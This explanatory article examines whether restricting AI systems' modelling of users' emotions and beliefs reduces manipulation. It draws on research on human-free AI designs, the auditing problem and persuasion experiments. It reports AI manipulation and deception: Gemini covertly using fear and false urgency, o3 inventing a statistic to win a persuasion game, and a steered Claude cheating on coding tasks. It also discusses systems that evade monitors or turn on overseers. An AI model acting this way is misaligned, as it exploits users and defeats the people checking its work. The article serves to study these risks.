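# Restricting AI's social and emotional modelling: effects on manipulation risk and user trust

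## What social and emotional modelling is, and where it can be restricted

In social modelling, an AI system infers what a person knows, believes, wants or is likely to do. In affective modelling, it infers the person's emotions and uses that inference to choose a reply. Chatbots built on large language models do both in ordinary conversation, and many also write in a friendly, sympathetic style. Critics worry that a system that can detect fear in a message and answer it kindly is well placed to manipulate the person who wrote it. One remedy is to restrict these abilities by withholding information about the user, training the model differently, or making it sound less warm. It is unclear whether such restrictions lower the risk of manipulation or only make it harder to see, and much depends on which ability is restricted and where.

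### Why language models learn about people

In pretraining, developers give a language model an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* why this teaches a model something about emotion. A frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model predicts text better if it can tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to beliefs and intentions, so a model learns to represent people's mental states even if developers don't set out to teach it to.

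Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples and on scores for its replies until it answers reliably in the role of an assistant. They cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and in the rest the model draws on what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining. A model's size also seems to affect how it represents emotions. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that a hierarchy of emotions emerges as models get larger, and that their mistakes in recognising emotions resemble people's.

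### Four things called "emotional AI"

Suppose a woman who has just lost her job writes to an investment firm's chat assistant. She says that she is scared, that her savings keep falling, and that she wants to move all of them tonight, and she asks where to put them. The phrase "emotional AI" covers at least four things that may happen before she gets an answer.

The assistant may infer that she is afraid. Models are worse at inferring emotions than their fluency suggests. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared models' guesses with the emotions writers had disclosed, and no model got above 0.4 accuracy without worked examples. Those models were of the GPT-4o generation, but newer ones have not obviously solved the problem. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven participants held 200 conversations with chatbots and labelled their own emotions turn by turn. The best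 of the eleven models then tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.278 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Scores were lowest in conversations that left the participant in a worse mood (0.195, against 0.287 where the mood improved), which suggests models may do worse with someone like the woman with the savings. With eleven participants, though, a few people can shift these averages a lot.

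The assistant may also infer what she believes, what she wants and who she is, for example that she expects the fall to continue, needs rent money by the end of the month and has a modest income. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, showed that such inferences form in ordinary chats and affect the reply. They gave a model a conversation to read and then asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. They learned to compress the internal state behind its answers into 128 numbers, then altered those numbers and wrote them back into the model. In one example, changing the inferred income from middle to low shifted the model's travel recommendations towards cheaper options, although the user's words stayed the same.

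Warmth is a matter of style. Bhat and Long (2025) audited six chatbots in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* and recorded Claude answering users with phrases such as "That must have been hard". Such a reply needs hardly any inference, since a fixed template could produce it for anyone who typed the word "scared".

Finally, the model has internal representations of emotion concepts such as fear, calm and desperation. These are patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Sofroniew and colleagues found such patterns for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same pattern can become active for the user's emotions, for those of a character in a story, or for the tone of the reply the model is about to write, and it is not evidence that the model feels the emotion.

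In practice, a model can be good at one of these things and poor at another. Lubrano and colleagues found that a model's rank at recognising emotions was only weakly related to its rank at predicting which reply a person would prefer, or at writing a good one. Opus 4.7 was the best model at ranking replies as the participant would, but the worst at predicting participants' yes-or-no judgements of how the chatbot should have behaved. So a developer who removes warmth has no reason to assume that the inference is gone too, and a model that reads emotions poorly may still be good at picking the reply a user will like.

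### Where a restriction can act

Developers can intervene at seven points, from the text a model learns from to the buttons on the screen.

The earliest point at which a developer can restrict this modelling is the training data. A developer could filter or rewrite emotional and persuasive material before pretraining, so that the firm's assistant learns from fewer exchanges in which frightened people talk about money. It is doubtful how far this can go, because nearly everything people write carries some trace of what they feel and want. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a plain-language account of the Claude research, describes pretraining data as a potentially powerful tool, but it proposes adding examples of composed and well-bounded empathy rather than removing emotion.

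The training signal is whatever fine-tuning rewards. Suppose the firm rewards replies that customers rate highly. A message that soothes the woman and steers her money into the firm's most expensive fund can then score as well as one that gives sound advice, and perhaps better. A restriction here would remove customer ratings from the signal, or penalise replies that win approval in this way.

After training, a developer can change the model's weights for every user and conversation, either by further fine-tuning or by editing out the parameters that carry an ability. A lighter intervention, called steering, leaves the weights alone and alters the activations while the model runs. Engineers add or subtract a direction in the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, such as the inference that a customer is afraid. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute of the user in Llama-3.1-8B,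 the targeted inference flipped in 78% of tests, but inferences about attributes they had not targeted also flipped in 37% on average. If emotions behave like the attributes in that experiment, suppressing "afraid" could also shift what the model infers about the customer's education or trust in AI.

User information supplied at run time is the easiest thing to withhold. The firm can keep the customer's age, balance and earlier chats from the assistant. Her message still reveals the lost job and the fear, so the assistant can still do a good deal of social modelling. The stored profile may also add little. When Lubrano and colleagues gave models each participant's mood ratings and psychological profile, most models' overall scores did not improve. Those scores measure prediction, however, and the profile could still help a system that is trying to persuade.

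A restriction on output style works by instructing the assistant to write neutrally or by filtering its replies. It removes sympathetic openings, but the recommendation that follows can stay the same, word for word.

That leaves product features, meaning everything the company builds around the model. Bhat and Long list memory of past conversations, text that appears as if someone were typing it, and human names and biographies. The company could remove the assistant's name and portrait, stop it from bringing up things users confided earlier, or delay any large transfer by a day. Bhat and Long's audit consisted of sixty prompted interactions by one researcher in early 2025, so it documents which features were on the market but cannot show how each one affects users.

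### Manipulation, trust and two kinds of compliance

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Persuasion here means influence through relevant and honest reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes influence without the person's full awareness or understanding from honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically, though it notes that the two are hard to separate in practice. The assistant persuades the woman if it truthfully tells her that selling now would lock in her losses, but manipulates her if it falsely tells her that the offer on the firm's fund closes at midnight.

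*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that "bypassing" is both too broad and too narrow as a criterion. People accept testimony without conscious deliberation and often rely on rules of thumb for good reason, yet a speaker who triggers either need not be manipulating them. Some manipulation also works through reasoning instead of bypassing it. The word "exploits" helps with those cases, because the woman does reason about the invented deadline, and her reasoning leads her to the choice the firm wants. Borderline cases remain, such as a true but frightening statistic chosen because she is already frightened.

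Definitions of harm also vary. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm, the wrong done to someone's capacity to reason, from outcome harm, a change of belief or behaviour that damages the person's interests. A failed attempt to manipulate causes process harm but not outcome harm. Legal definitions can be narrower. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, covers manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

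Trust is a user's belief that a system is competent and well-intentioned, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Reliance is acting on the system's advice, which they measure through users' decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of decision-making with AI and note that people may rely on a system they don't trust much because they have to. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among students, who said in interviews that human experts were more trustworthy sources than AI but turned to AI more because asking it had fewer social downsides. Trust scores are therefore no substitute for measuring behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of the available questionnaires, adds that a score, whether high or low, doesn't establish good judgement.

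The useful measure for judging a restriction is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A cold and clumsy assistant might reduce over-reliance by increasing under-reliance. The woman would then ignore both the sales pitch for the expensive fund and the warning about it.

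Some studies call reliance "compliance", which can be confused with instruction compliance, the degree to which the system follows its instructions and rules. The assistant shows instruction compliance if it recommends no particular funds when the firm has forbidden it to. The woman is relying on the assistant if she moves her money as it suggests. More instruction compliance does not necessarily mean less manipulation, because the instructions may come from someone who wants to manipulate.

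Predictability is how well users or developers can foresee what a system will do, including whether its behaviour stays the same when only the user's tone changes. A developer can test this by sending the savings question twice with the same facts, once in a panicked tone and once in a calm one, and comparing the advice. A difference in the recommended fund needs explaining, though a difference in sympathy may be harmless.

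### Telling reduction from displacement and concealment

If the firm strips all warmth from its assistant, the effect on manipulation could be reduction, displacement or concealment. In reduction, the assistant manipulates customers less. In displacement, it achieves the same influence by another route, such as quoting only the fund's best years where it used to offer sympathy. In concealment, the influence or its internal cause remains and only the visible signs disappear. For example, the transcript may read as neutral while a representation of the customer's fear still determines which argument she gets. Telling these apart takes three measurements, made before and after the restriction.

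| | Effect on beliefs and decisions | Visible signs of influence | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Less manipulated change; people still act on good reasons | Fewer, including signs of other tactics | The cause is gone, or no longer affects replies |
| Displacement | About the same as before | The restricted kind falls and another kind appears | A different mechanism may now drive the reply |
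| Concealment | About the same, or lower only under test conditions | Gone | The cause is still present and can still affect replies |

The strongest evidence for keeping the first two measurements separate comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option, or read a slanted set of information cards. In the investment task, they divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake real bonus money on their choice. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

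In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a cue when the instructions asked for them and 8.8% when they did not. Both versions changed minds more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, though the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Counting only cues would have shown a reduction of about 70%, even though the effect on people hardly changed.

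Akbulut and colleagues count every change of mind in their experiment, whether good or bad arguments produced it, so they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative". One way to distinguish manipulation from other persuasion is to have the assistant recommend the worse option in some trials and the better one in others. A restriction that reduces manipulation should then weaken the influence of the bad advice more than that of the good advice.

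The internal measurement guards against a system that behaves well only under test. Anthropic reports that strengthening a "desperate" representation inside Claude made it cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes with no emotional language in the output. If a restriction reduces the effects on people but leaves their cause inside the model, the firm has little assurance that the reduction will hold outside the conditions it tested.

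It is hard to tell from a language model's activations whether it has a model of the user. Researchers often use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read an attribute from those activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used them to read users' demographic attributes from a Llama 2 chat model, with accuracies that *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) puts at 0.94 to 0.98. The later paper tested a classifier on the same task that saw only the surface wording and contained no language model. That classifier reached 0.76 to 0.90 even when it was trained on conversations written by one model and tested on conversations written by another. The probes may therefore have picked up wording rather than a model of the user, though the result does not rule out such a model.

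A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes that identified users' demographic groups from their introductions with 100% accuracy. Holmov and colleagues built probes in the same style for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.99 on texts with explicit cues but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on them. An auditor using the wrong probe could therefore conclude that the firm's assistant infers nothing about its customers when it still does. Better evidence comes from changing the representation, checking whether the reply changes, and comparing the result with the effect of a random change of the same size. For the user attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, the targeted change flipped 78% of the model's answers, while the random change flipped 13%.

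## The case for AI that does not model people

The most thorough restriction on social modelling would be to build an AI system that never learned to do it. Before chatbots came into wide use, several AI safety researchers argued for exploring this. They worried that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people) could fool the people who check its work. A system with little information about people would be less able to do so.

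### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described one version in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user. A behaviorist genie may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. They might let it predict how many people board a train at eight in the morning, but not work out what one of its programmers believes and fears. The name refers to behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied what animals and people do rather than their inner lives.

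Yudkowsky hoped this restriction would lessen several dangers. A system without a detailed model of its programmers would be less able to deceive or manipulate them. It would also be less likely to commit "mindcrime", which means simulating a person in enough detail that the simulation can suffer. It would not model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which might otherwise influence it through the simulation. If the restriction also covered its own mind, it would have more trouble redesigning itself into something more powerful. Most of these dangers are remote from chatbots, but they explain why he wanted to bar the modelling itself and not only its misuse, since a simulated person might suffer even if the system manipulates nobody.

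The designers would still have a system extremely good with material objects and technology. Yudkowsky thought this was enough for some achievements that could change humanity's prospects. The "STEM AI" proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a similar appeal because it would confine a powerful system to science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

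Yudkowsky acknowledged that the restriction would block obvious ways of teaching the system what people value, and that most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain. Designers would also need a reliable way to tell whenever the system was modelling a person, even indirectly through things people had partly affected, which include roads, prices and nearly all text. In one design, the system detects such cases itself and hands them to an approved model. In another, the designers use only algorithms they understand, rule out self-improvement, and have human monitors approve each new subject. Yudkowsky recognised that human approval would be hard to sustain if a new case came up every second. Checking 86,400 cases a day at one minute each would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

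Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned this approach in a comment on Arbital. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety, and he doubted that they would gain much by it. He argued that if a system behaves well until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up some other way. This second objection is serious. The best answer is that designers may fail to find the fault, in which case it matters how much damage the fault can do.

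### Auditing a system that models its auditors

The fullest defence of the idea is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at MIRI. They use "human models" to mean models that a system learns from what people say they want, choose or approve of, and models that imitate how people think. The definition is broad enough to include a program that only predicts whether people will answer yes or no to a proposal.

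Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument starts from the gap between what people would want on reflection and what looks good to them with limited time and information. Suppose developers ask an AGI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They run it on invented city data, then on stranger data, and each time the design looks reasonable and comes with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant think the developers should be more reassured if the system has learned about transit and not about people, because its design probably looks good because it is good. A system that has also learned what people approve of can produce a design that looks good but isn't, and the developers have only their own judgement to test it with.

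A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Let *g* be the share of the system's designs that are good, and suppose all of these look good. Let *f* be the share of bad designs that also look good. The chance that an approved design is good is then *g* / (*g* + *f*(1 − *g*)). The table uses 1,000 designs, 10% of them good, to compare a system whose bad designs rarely look good with one whose bad designs usually do.

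| | 5% of bad designs look good | 60% of bad designs look good |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs approved | 100 | 100 |
| Bad designs approved | 45 | 540 |
| Chance that an approved design is good | 69% | 16% |
| The same chance after a further, independent test | 98% | 79% |

The auditors are equally careful in both columns and pass every good design, but in the second column their approval is poor evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. When a system models people, its outputs share more information with human judgement, so an audit that relies on human judgement is less independent. They compare this to an exam, where the mark of a student who has studied only past papers increasingly reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

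The last row of the table assumes a second test that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as a passenger simulation that all the good designs but only 5% of the remaining bad ones pass. Adding this test undoes most of the damage without reducing the system's knowledge of people. It works only if designs that fool people are no more likely than other bad designs to pass the simulation, and for many tasks nobody has such a test.

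The table also assumes the same share of good designs in both columns, which favours Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, because a system that understands passengers may design better stations. But the share in the second column would have to rise from 10% to 57% for an approved design to be as likely to be good as one in the first.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Developers who notice a flawed design will reject it, debug the system and try again, which unintentionally favours versions whose flaws they miss. If each new version is equally likely to be of the 5% kind or the 60% kind, and the team keeps the first version whose design passes an audit, it will end up with the 60% kind about 82% of the time. Kumar and Garrabrant still consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that uses a human model as it works,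 because that system optimises against human judgement far more often than developers debug it.

### Bugs and "design space"

Kumar and Garrabrant next consider what happens if researchers find a sound theory of safe AI but make a mistake in programming it. A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on its information. They would rather that information had little to do with human preferences, since the worst outcomes depend on information about those preferences. If programmers reverse a sign in a system built to promote what people value, it may pursue what people most want to avoid, whereas the same mistake in a system that solves puzzles is unlikely to be as bad. If a system accurately encodes people's values and acts to satisfy them, outsiders who want to control it can also threaten what those people value.

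Manipulation is another of these risks. A faulty system with a good psychological model of its overseers could infer which mistakes they tend to make and which loopholes they would overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space means all the systems programmers might build, arranged by similarity, so a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

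They offer no way to measure that distance, and the claim isn't obviously true of every system. A bank's fraud detector contains plenty of information about which scams succeed, but an ordinary bug wouldn't make it run scams, because it has no objective that a scam would serve and no way to talk to customers. The claim is more plausible for an investment firm's chat assistant, which talks to customers and may have a sales target. How close a system is to manipulating people depends on its objectives and its contact with them, as well as on how much accurate information it has about them.

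*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of Garrabrant's later conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant still thought that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, but his chief concern had become that overseers could not tell the two apart by looking inside the system. He said that after twenty years of work they might be able to distinguish superintelligent reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to manipulate them from one that models them for legitimate reasons.

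This argument is better than the original because it doesn't require modelling to be harmful in itself or likely to turn harmful. It supports a ban on the grounds that overseers could enforce it. Exam halls ban phones for the same reason. Most phone use is innocent, but an invigilator who sees a phone can't tell what it is being used for.

### What oversight teaches a system

An AI designed not to model people can still learn about them from human oversight. If developers train a physics system only on results, such as whether its predictions match experiments, their feedback need contain very little information about people. If they also grade its reasoning, the grades reflect how people think reasoning should go. Shah suspected that any correct standard for judging reasoning contains some of this human information, so a system supervised this way would absorb some of it. He guessed, using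 numbers he admitted were made up, that grading the reasoning would increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, while the increase might be 1% in a sales or marketing system, which already contains a lot of it.

Garrabrant first raised the point in his conversation with Shah, as a cost of supervised approaches, and Shah said he hadn't appreciated it before. In his later summary, posted as a comment on Bensinger's page, Shah treats it as the main argument for the other side. A developer who insists that the system learn nothing about people must give up human oversight of how it thinks, and that oversight might make the system much safer.

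Both options carry a risk. A system that works out its own way of reasoning may become too alien for anyone to follow, while one that people teach to reason will learn about its teachers. Garrabrant did not claim to know which is worse. He wanted research on both because neither satisfied him, and because far fewer people were working on systems without human models. Shah thought a plan built on human oversight was many times more likely to work. They disagree mostly about how well oversight will succeed. Someone as pessimistic about it as Garrabrant has reason to prefer a system that needs less of it, even if that system has serious drawbacks.

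### Useful tasks lead back to people

Most objections to a system without human models concern its usefulness, and Kumar and Garrabrant raise several themselves. The transit system is for people, so its designer needs to know something about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it. And modelling people may be the best way to do some tasks well, if success depends on reproducing aspects of human thought.

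People leave out much of what they want when they state a goal. If a city asks for the shortest average journey, a system that takes the goal literally may leave behind passengers who can't climb stairs, because the city didn't mention them. Developers therefore try to build systems that infer what users mean, and Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how to automate this without human models. The same problem arises when the woman tells the firm's assistant to move all her savings tonight. An assistant that can't tell a considered order from a panicked one has little basis for deciding whether to carry out her instruction.

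Some tasks can be done without modelling people. Shah and Garrabrant mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and programs that play Go. But these systems are specialised, and in 2021 Shah would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people. When an audience member asked how a system ignorant of people could achieve anything decisive, Garrabrant suggested little beyond brain scanning and admitted that he had no good explanation based on today's physics.

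Kumar and Garrabrant said they didn't intend their arguments to be decisive. They argued that developers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one, so developers should probably decide early. Shah preferred to treat human modelling as a scale, with a system's place on it depending mostly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. He favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which requires no new technique.

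### Influence without a model of minds

A system may also influence people without representing what they think. Suppose the firm's assistant tries a thousand opening lines and keeps whichever is followed by the most transfers. That line may well work on frightened customers, although nothing in the system represents fear. Skinner similarly trained pigeons by rewarding what they did, without needing a theory of what pigeons believe. Researchers have since tested whether language models can persuade people without theory of mind.

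This is a problem for the behaviorist genie, whose approved models might well include statistical ones of this kind. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition covers the assistant, because a program that predicts approval counts as a human model. But a ban based on that definition would also cover every other system that learns from people's reactions, including ordinary recommendation and advertising software, and the developer would have to keep such reactions out of training altogether.

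A capable system might also rebuild what its designers left out, whether they switched off a component that predicts people or filtered people out of the data. If it can teach itself to repair an unfamiliar machine, it can presumably teach itself to predict people, as long as it can observe them and doing so helps with its task. Shah made a similar argument about systems far more intelligent than humans. A system with goals would benefit from more resources, so it would have reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could then learn about them quickly and turn on its overseers. For systems only somewhat beyond human ability, he mostly accepted that ignorance of people would make them safer.

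Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such ignorance forever. Yudkowsky had anticipated the problem on Arbital, where he required that any ban on modelling minds survive the system's changes to itself, and that a simpler system not create human models where its designers weren't looking. He did not claim to know how to meet these conditions.

### Hiding people from the system to make it honest

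Christiano returned to the idea with a different aim in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Suppose developers train a system to answer questions by rewarding answers that human judges accept. The system may learn to answer honestly, or it may learn what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which is to predict what a human would say. The two policies give different answers only where the judges are wrong, and training may well produce the instrumental one if it is easier to learn. If developers withheld information about people, predicting what they would say would become harder, and honest answering might become the easier policy to learn.

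Christiano set out the proposal and then argued against it. Everything people make, including tools and buildings, reveals something about how they think. A system could use this information to arrive at a policy somewhere between honesty and prediction. It could also learn to translate its own picture of the world into its judges' picture, including their mistakes. Hiding information can't prevent this, because the judged answers already reveal how the judges see things. More generally, he distrusted any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He granted that hiding information would defeat some of his own arguments for why honest answers are hard to obtain, but he would return to it only if other approaches failed.

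It would also be hard to check that the hiding had worked. A developer could train a second model to look for facts about people in the first model's internal states, but the results would be as inconclusive as a probe's, and the second model might have learned those facts independently.

### What carries over to models trained on human text

Today's chatbots are pretrained on enormous quantities of human text, which Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid. They expected a system trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video from people. The strict form of the behaviorist genie is therefore no guide to these chatbots, and neither is Christiano's proposal. If a firm withholds a customer's age and balance from its assistant, the model still has everything it has learned about customers in general. Researchers have also tried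 to remove knowledge from trained models, but that is different from never supplying it.

The audit argument still holds, and it doesn't assume that the system has hidden intentions. A chatbot learns a lot in training about what people find convincing, so when people find its advice convincing, that is weaker evidence that the advice is good than it would be for a system without that information. How much weaker depends on whether training also rewarded approval, because a model can represent what people like without being optimised to exploit it. This is a reason to use checks that don't depend on anyone's impression of the advice. The firm can do this without limiting what its assistant knows about customers, by comparing the fees the assistant quotes with the fund's own documents and counting how often it recommends the fund that earns the firm the most.

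Garrabrant's argument from oversight holds up less well, because a monitor can no longer treat any modelling of people as a warning sign. If it raised an alarm whenever the assistant represented a customer's fear, it would do so during honest and helpful conversations too. The overseer would instead have to distinguish inferring fear in order to help from inferring it in order to exploit, which Garrabrant thought hopeless for superintelligent systems. The distinction may be easier to draw in present models, but that would need to be tested by experiments on their internal representations. The arguments of 2019 and 2021 can't settle it.

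Even when a model already has the information, the argument from bugs still gives a reason to limit damage by restricting the other ingredients of manipulation. A firm can drop the sales target or prevent the assistant from making large transfers by itself. It can also follow Shah's advice about tasks and use such models for engineering sooner than for selling.

These arguments don't support making a chatbot slightly worse at understanding people. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted human modelling done very well or not at all, and most restrictions a company can apply to a finished model produce something in between. An assistant that is worse at recognising fear may be just as good at selling, and it is less likely to notice that the woman with the savings ought to wait until morning.

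## Persuasion when the system knows less about the user

A firm cannot make a chatbot trained on human text ignorant of people in general, but it can limit what it tells the chatbot about each customer. If the chatbot needs information about a particular customer to change their mind, it should persuade them less often without it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, persuasion fell severely without such information when the target was a strictly logical computer program, but much less when the targets were people.

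### A game that punishes saying too much

Theory of mind means understanding behaviour through the mental states behind it, and "planning" theory of mind means using that understanding to work out how to change someone's mind. Most persuasion experiments can't show whether a persuader has planning theory of mind, because a stock argument may work on many people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which stock arguments usually fail.

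A persuader and a target exchange text messages about three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, which in a scenario about AI policy are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows how each proposal affects each of the three, nine facts in all, and wants the target to choose A. The target doesn't know four of these facts. It scores each proposal by adding a point for every effect it likes and subtracting one for every effect it dislikes.

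Moore and colleagues chose the facts so that the target starts out preferring C and would prefer B if it knew everything. It prefers A only if it learns two particular facts without learning the other two. In their example, the target likes safety, speed and trust. For the example to work, the five facts it already has must put C one point ahead of A and B.

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Its choice |
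|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five facts it began with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its earlier choice in a tie |
| C also weakens safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B also speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The target stays with C if the persuader says too little and switches to B if the persuader says everything. Guessing rarely works. If a persuader states *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]. The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then stating both helpful ones. The chance of winning peaks at about 7.5%, when *n* is six.

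Each game had two versions. In the "revealed" version, the persuader could see what the target knew and liked. In the "hidden" version, the persuader had to ask or guess, much as the investment firm's assistant would if the firm withheld a customer's profile.

### The same persuader against a program and against people

In the first experiment, the target was a program Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It believed every fact it heard, answered questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully, volunteered nothing, and chose the proposal with the highest score. Flattery and urgency had no effect on it. In the second experiment, people played the target. They were assigned likes and dislikes and received a $1 bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those preferences. In the third, people chose according to their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from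 a survey.

The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The researchers compared it with human persuaders. The human results against the bot came from the researchers' earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), in which people clearly beat o1-preview, an older OpenAI model.

| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed | Games, hidden and revealed |
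|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | about 200 each |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% | 202 and 199 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% | 43 and 35 |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% | 44 and 62 |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% | 23 and 18 |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% | 57 and 48 |

o3 did no better than guessing when the bot's mental states were hidden. Human persuaders coped with this condition because they asked more questions about what the bot knew or wanted (an average of 6.1, compared with 4.7 for o3) and stated fewer facts (2.5, compared with 5.3). In one transcript, o3 praised proposal A for its speed and public trust in three consecutive messages before asking the bot's opinion of either quality, and the bot disliked both.

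With people as targets, o3 averaged only 0.4 questions per hidden game in the second experiment and still won half of them. Moore and colleagues then calculated that the rational bot, given the same facts, would have sided with o3 in only 2% of those games. So o3 was winning by some means other than supplying the right two facts.

Part of the explanation is that human targets say what they care about without being asked, so the persuader can skip the step that o3 does badly. They may also have given way to the other player when two proposals looked equally good, which the bot never did. Still, their choices were at least as good as the bot's in virtually every game, and better in 19%. They seldom found the best proposal, though, and their average bonus was nine cents.

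The transcripts suggest another explanation, which is that o3 persuaded targets by making things up. In a hidden game about school lunches, a target favoured proposal A because it offered more choice. o3 replied that the extra options would waste 15–20% of the food and cancel most of the savings, and the target switched to B. o3 invented that figure, since the game's materials list only whether a proposal raises or lowers the school's costs, student choice and animal welfare. Moore and colleagues did not count such inventions, and a few published transcripts can't show how often they decided a game. But to invent a drawback, a model needs to know nothing about the listener except the objection they have just typed.

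### How much the small samples can bear

The 94% in the third experiment represents 17 wins in 18 games, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that knowing a person's mind makes o3 far more persuasive. Moore and colleagues had planned 200 games per condition but lowered the target to 100 because too many participants dropped out. They then kept a game only if the target's first choice matched the values the researchers had assigned or inferred, which removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third. They also excluded unfinished games, 47 in the second experiment and 52 in the third. In the third experiment, the matching rule removed three-quarters of o3's completed games and about half of the human persuaders'.

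The result depends heavily on this rule. In the games the rule kept, revealing the target's mental states multiplied o3's odds of winning by about 22. When the researchers included the discarded games, the factor fell to about 1.8, which chance could explain. The second analysis has its own flaw, since some targets in the restored games may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a gap that shrinks so much.

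Another claim from the third experiment, that revealed information helped o3 more than it helped people, does not hold up when the discarded games are restored, or after a Holm correction for testing several hypotheses at once. o3's lead over human persuaders in the revealed version holds up better. It is clear when all the games are included, though under the strict rule the corrected p-value is 0.051, just over the usual threshold.

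Even without access to people's mental states, o3 persuaded them far more often than random disclosure would, and this finding held in every check. When the discarded games are included, o3 also beat human persuaders in the hidden version of the third experiment. For a firm considering withholding user profiles, these results matter more than the 94% figure.

The reason o3 failed against the bot is less clear. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates situations with persuasive moves and has no causal model of the target's mind, but they acknowledge that weak multi-step planning or working memory could produce the same scores. Another possible cause is the bot's unhelpful manner, which is unlike nearly all the conversation a language model learns from.

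### Changing beliefs without saying anything

Models released after o3 can plan around beliefs, at least when they know what everyone has seen. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 40 people tasks in which they had to make a character believe something by moving objects and characters around. For example, a player could make a hotel guest wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard by putting it there in front of her, sending her out and then moving it. Some of the 600 tasks required a character to hold a belief about another character's belief.

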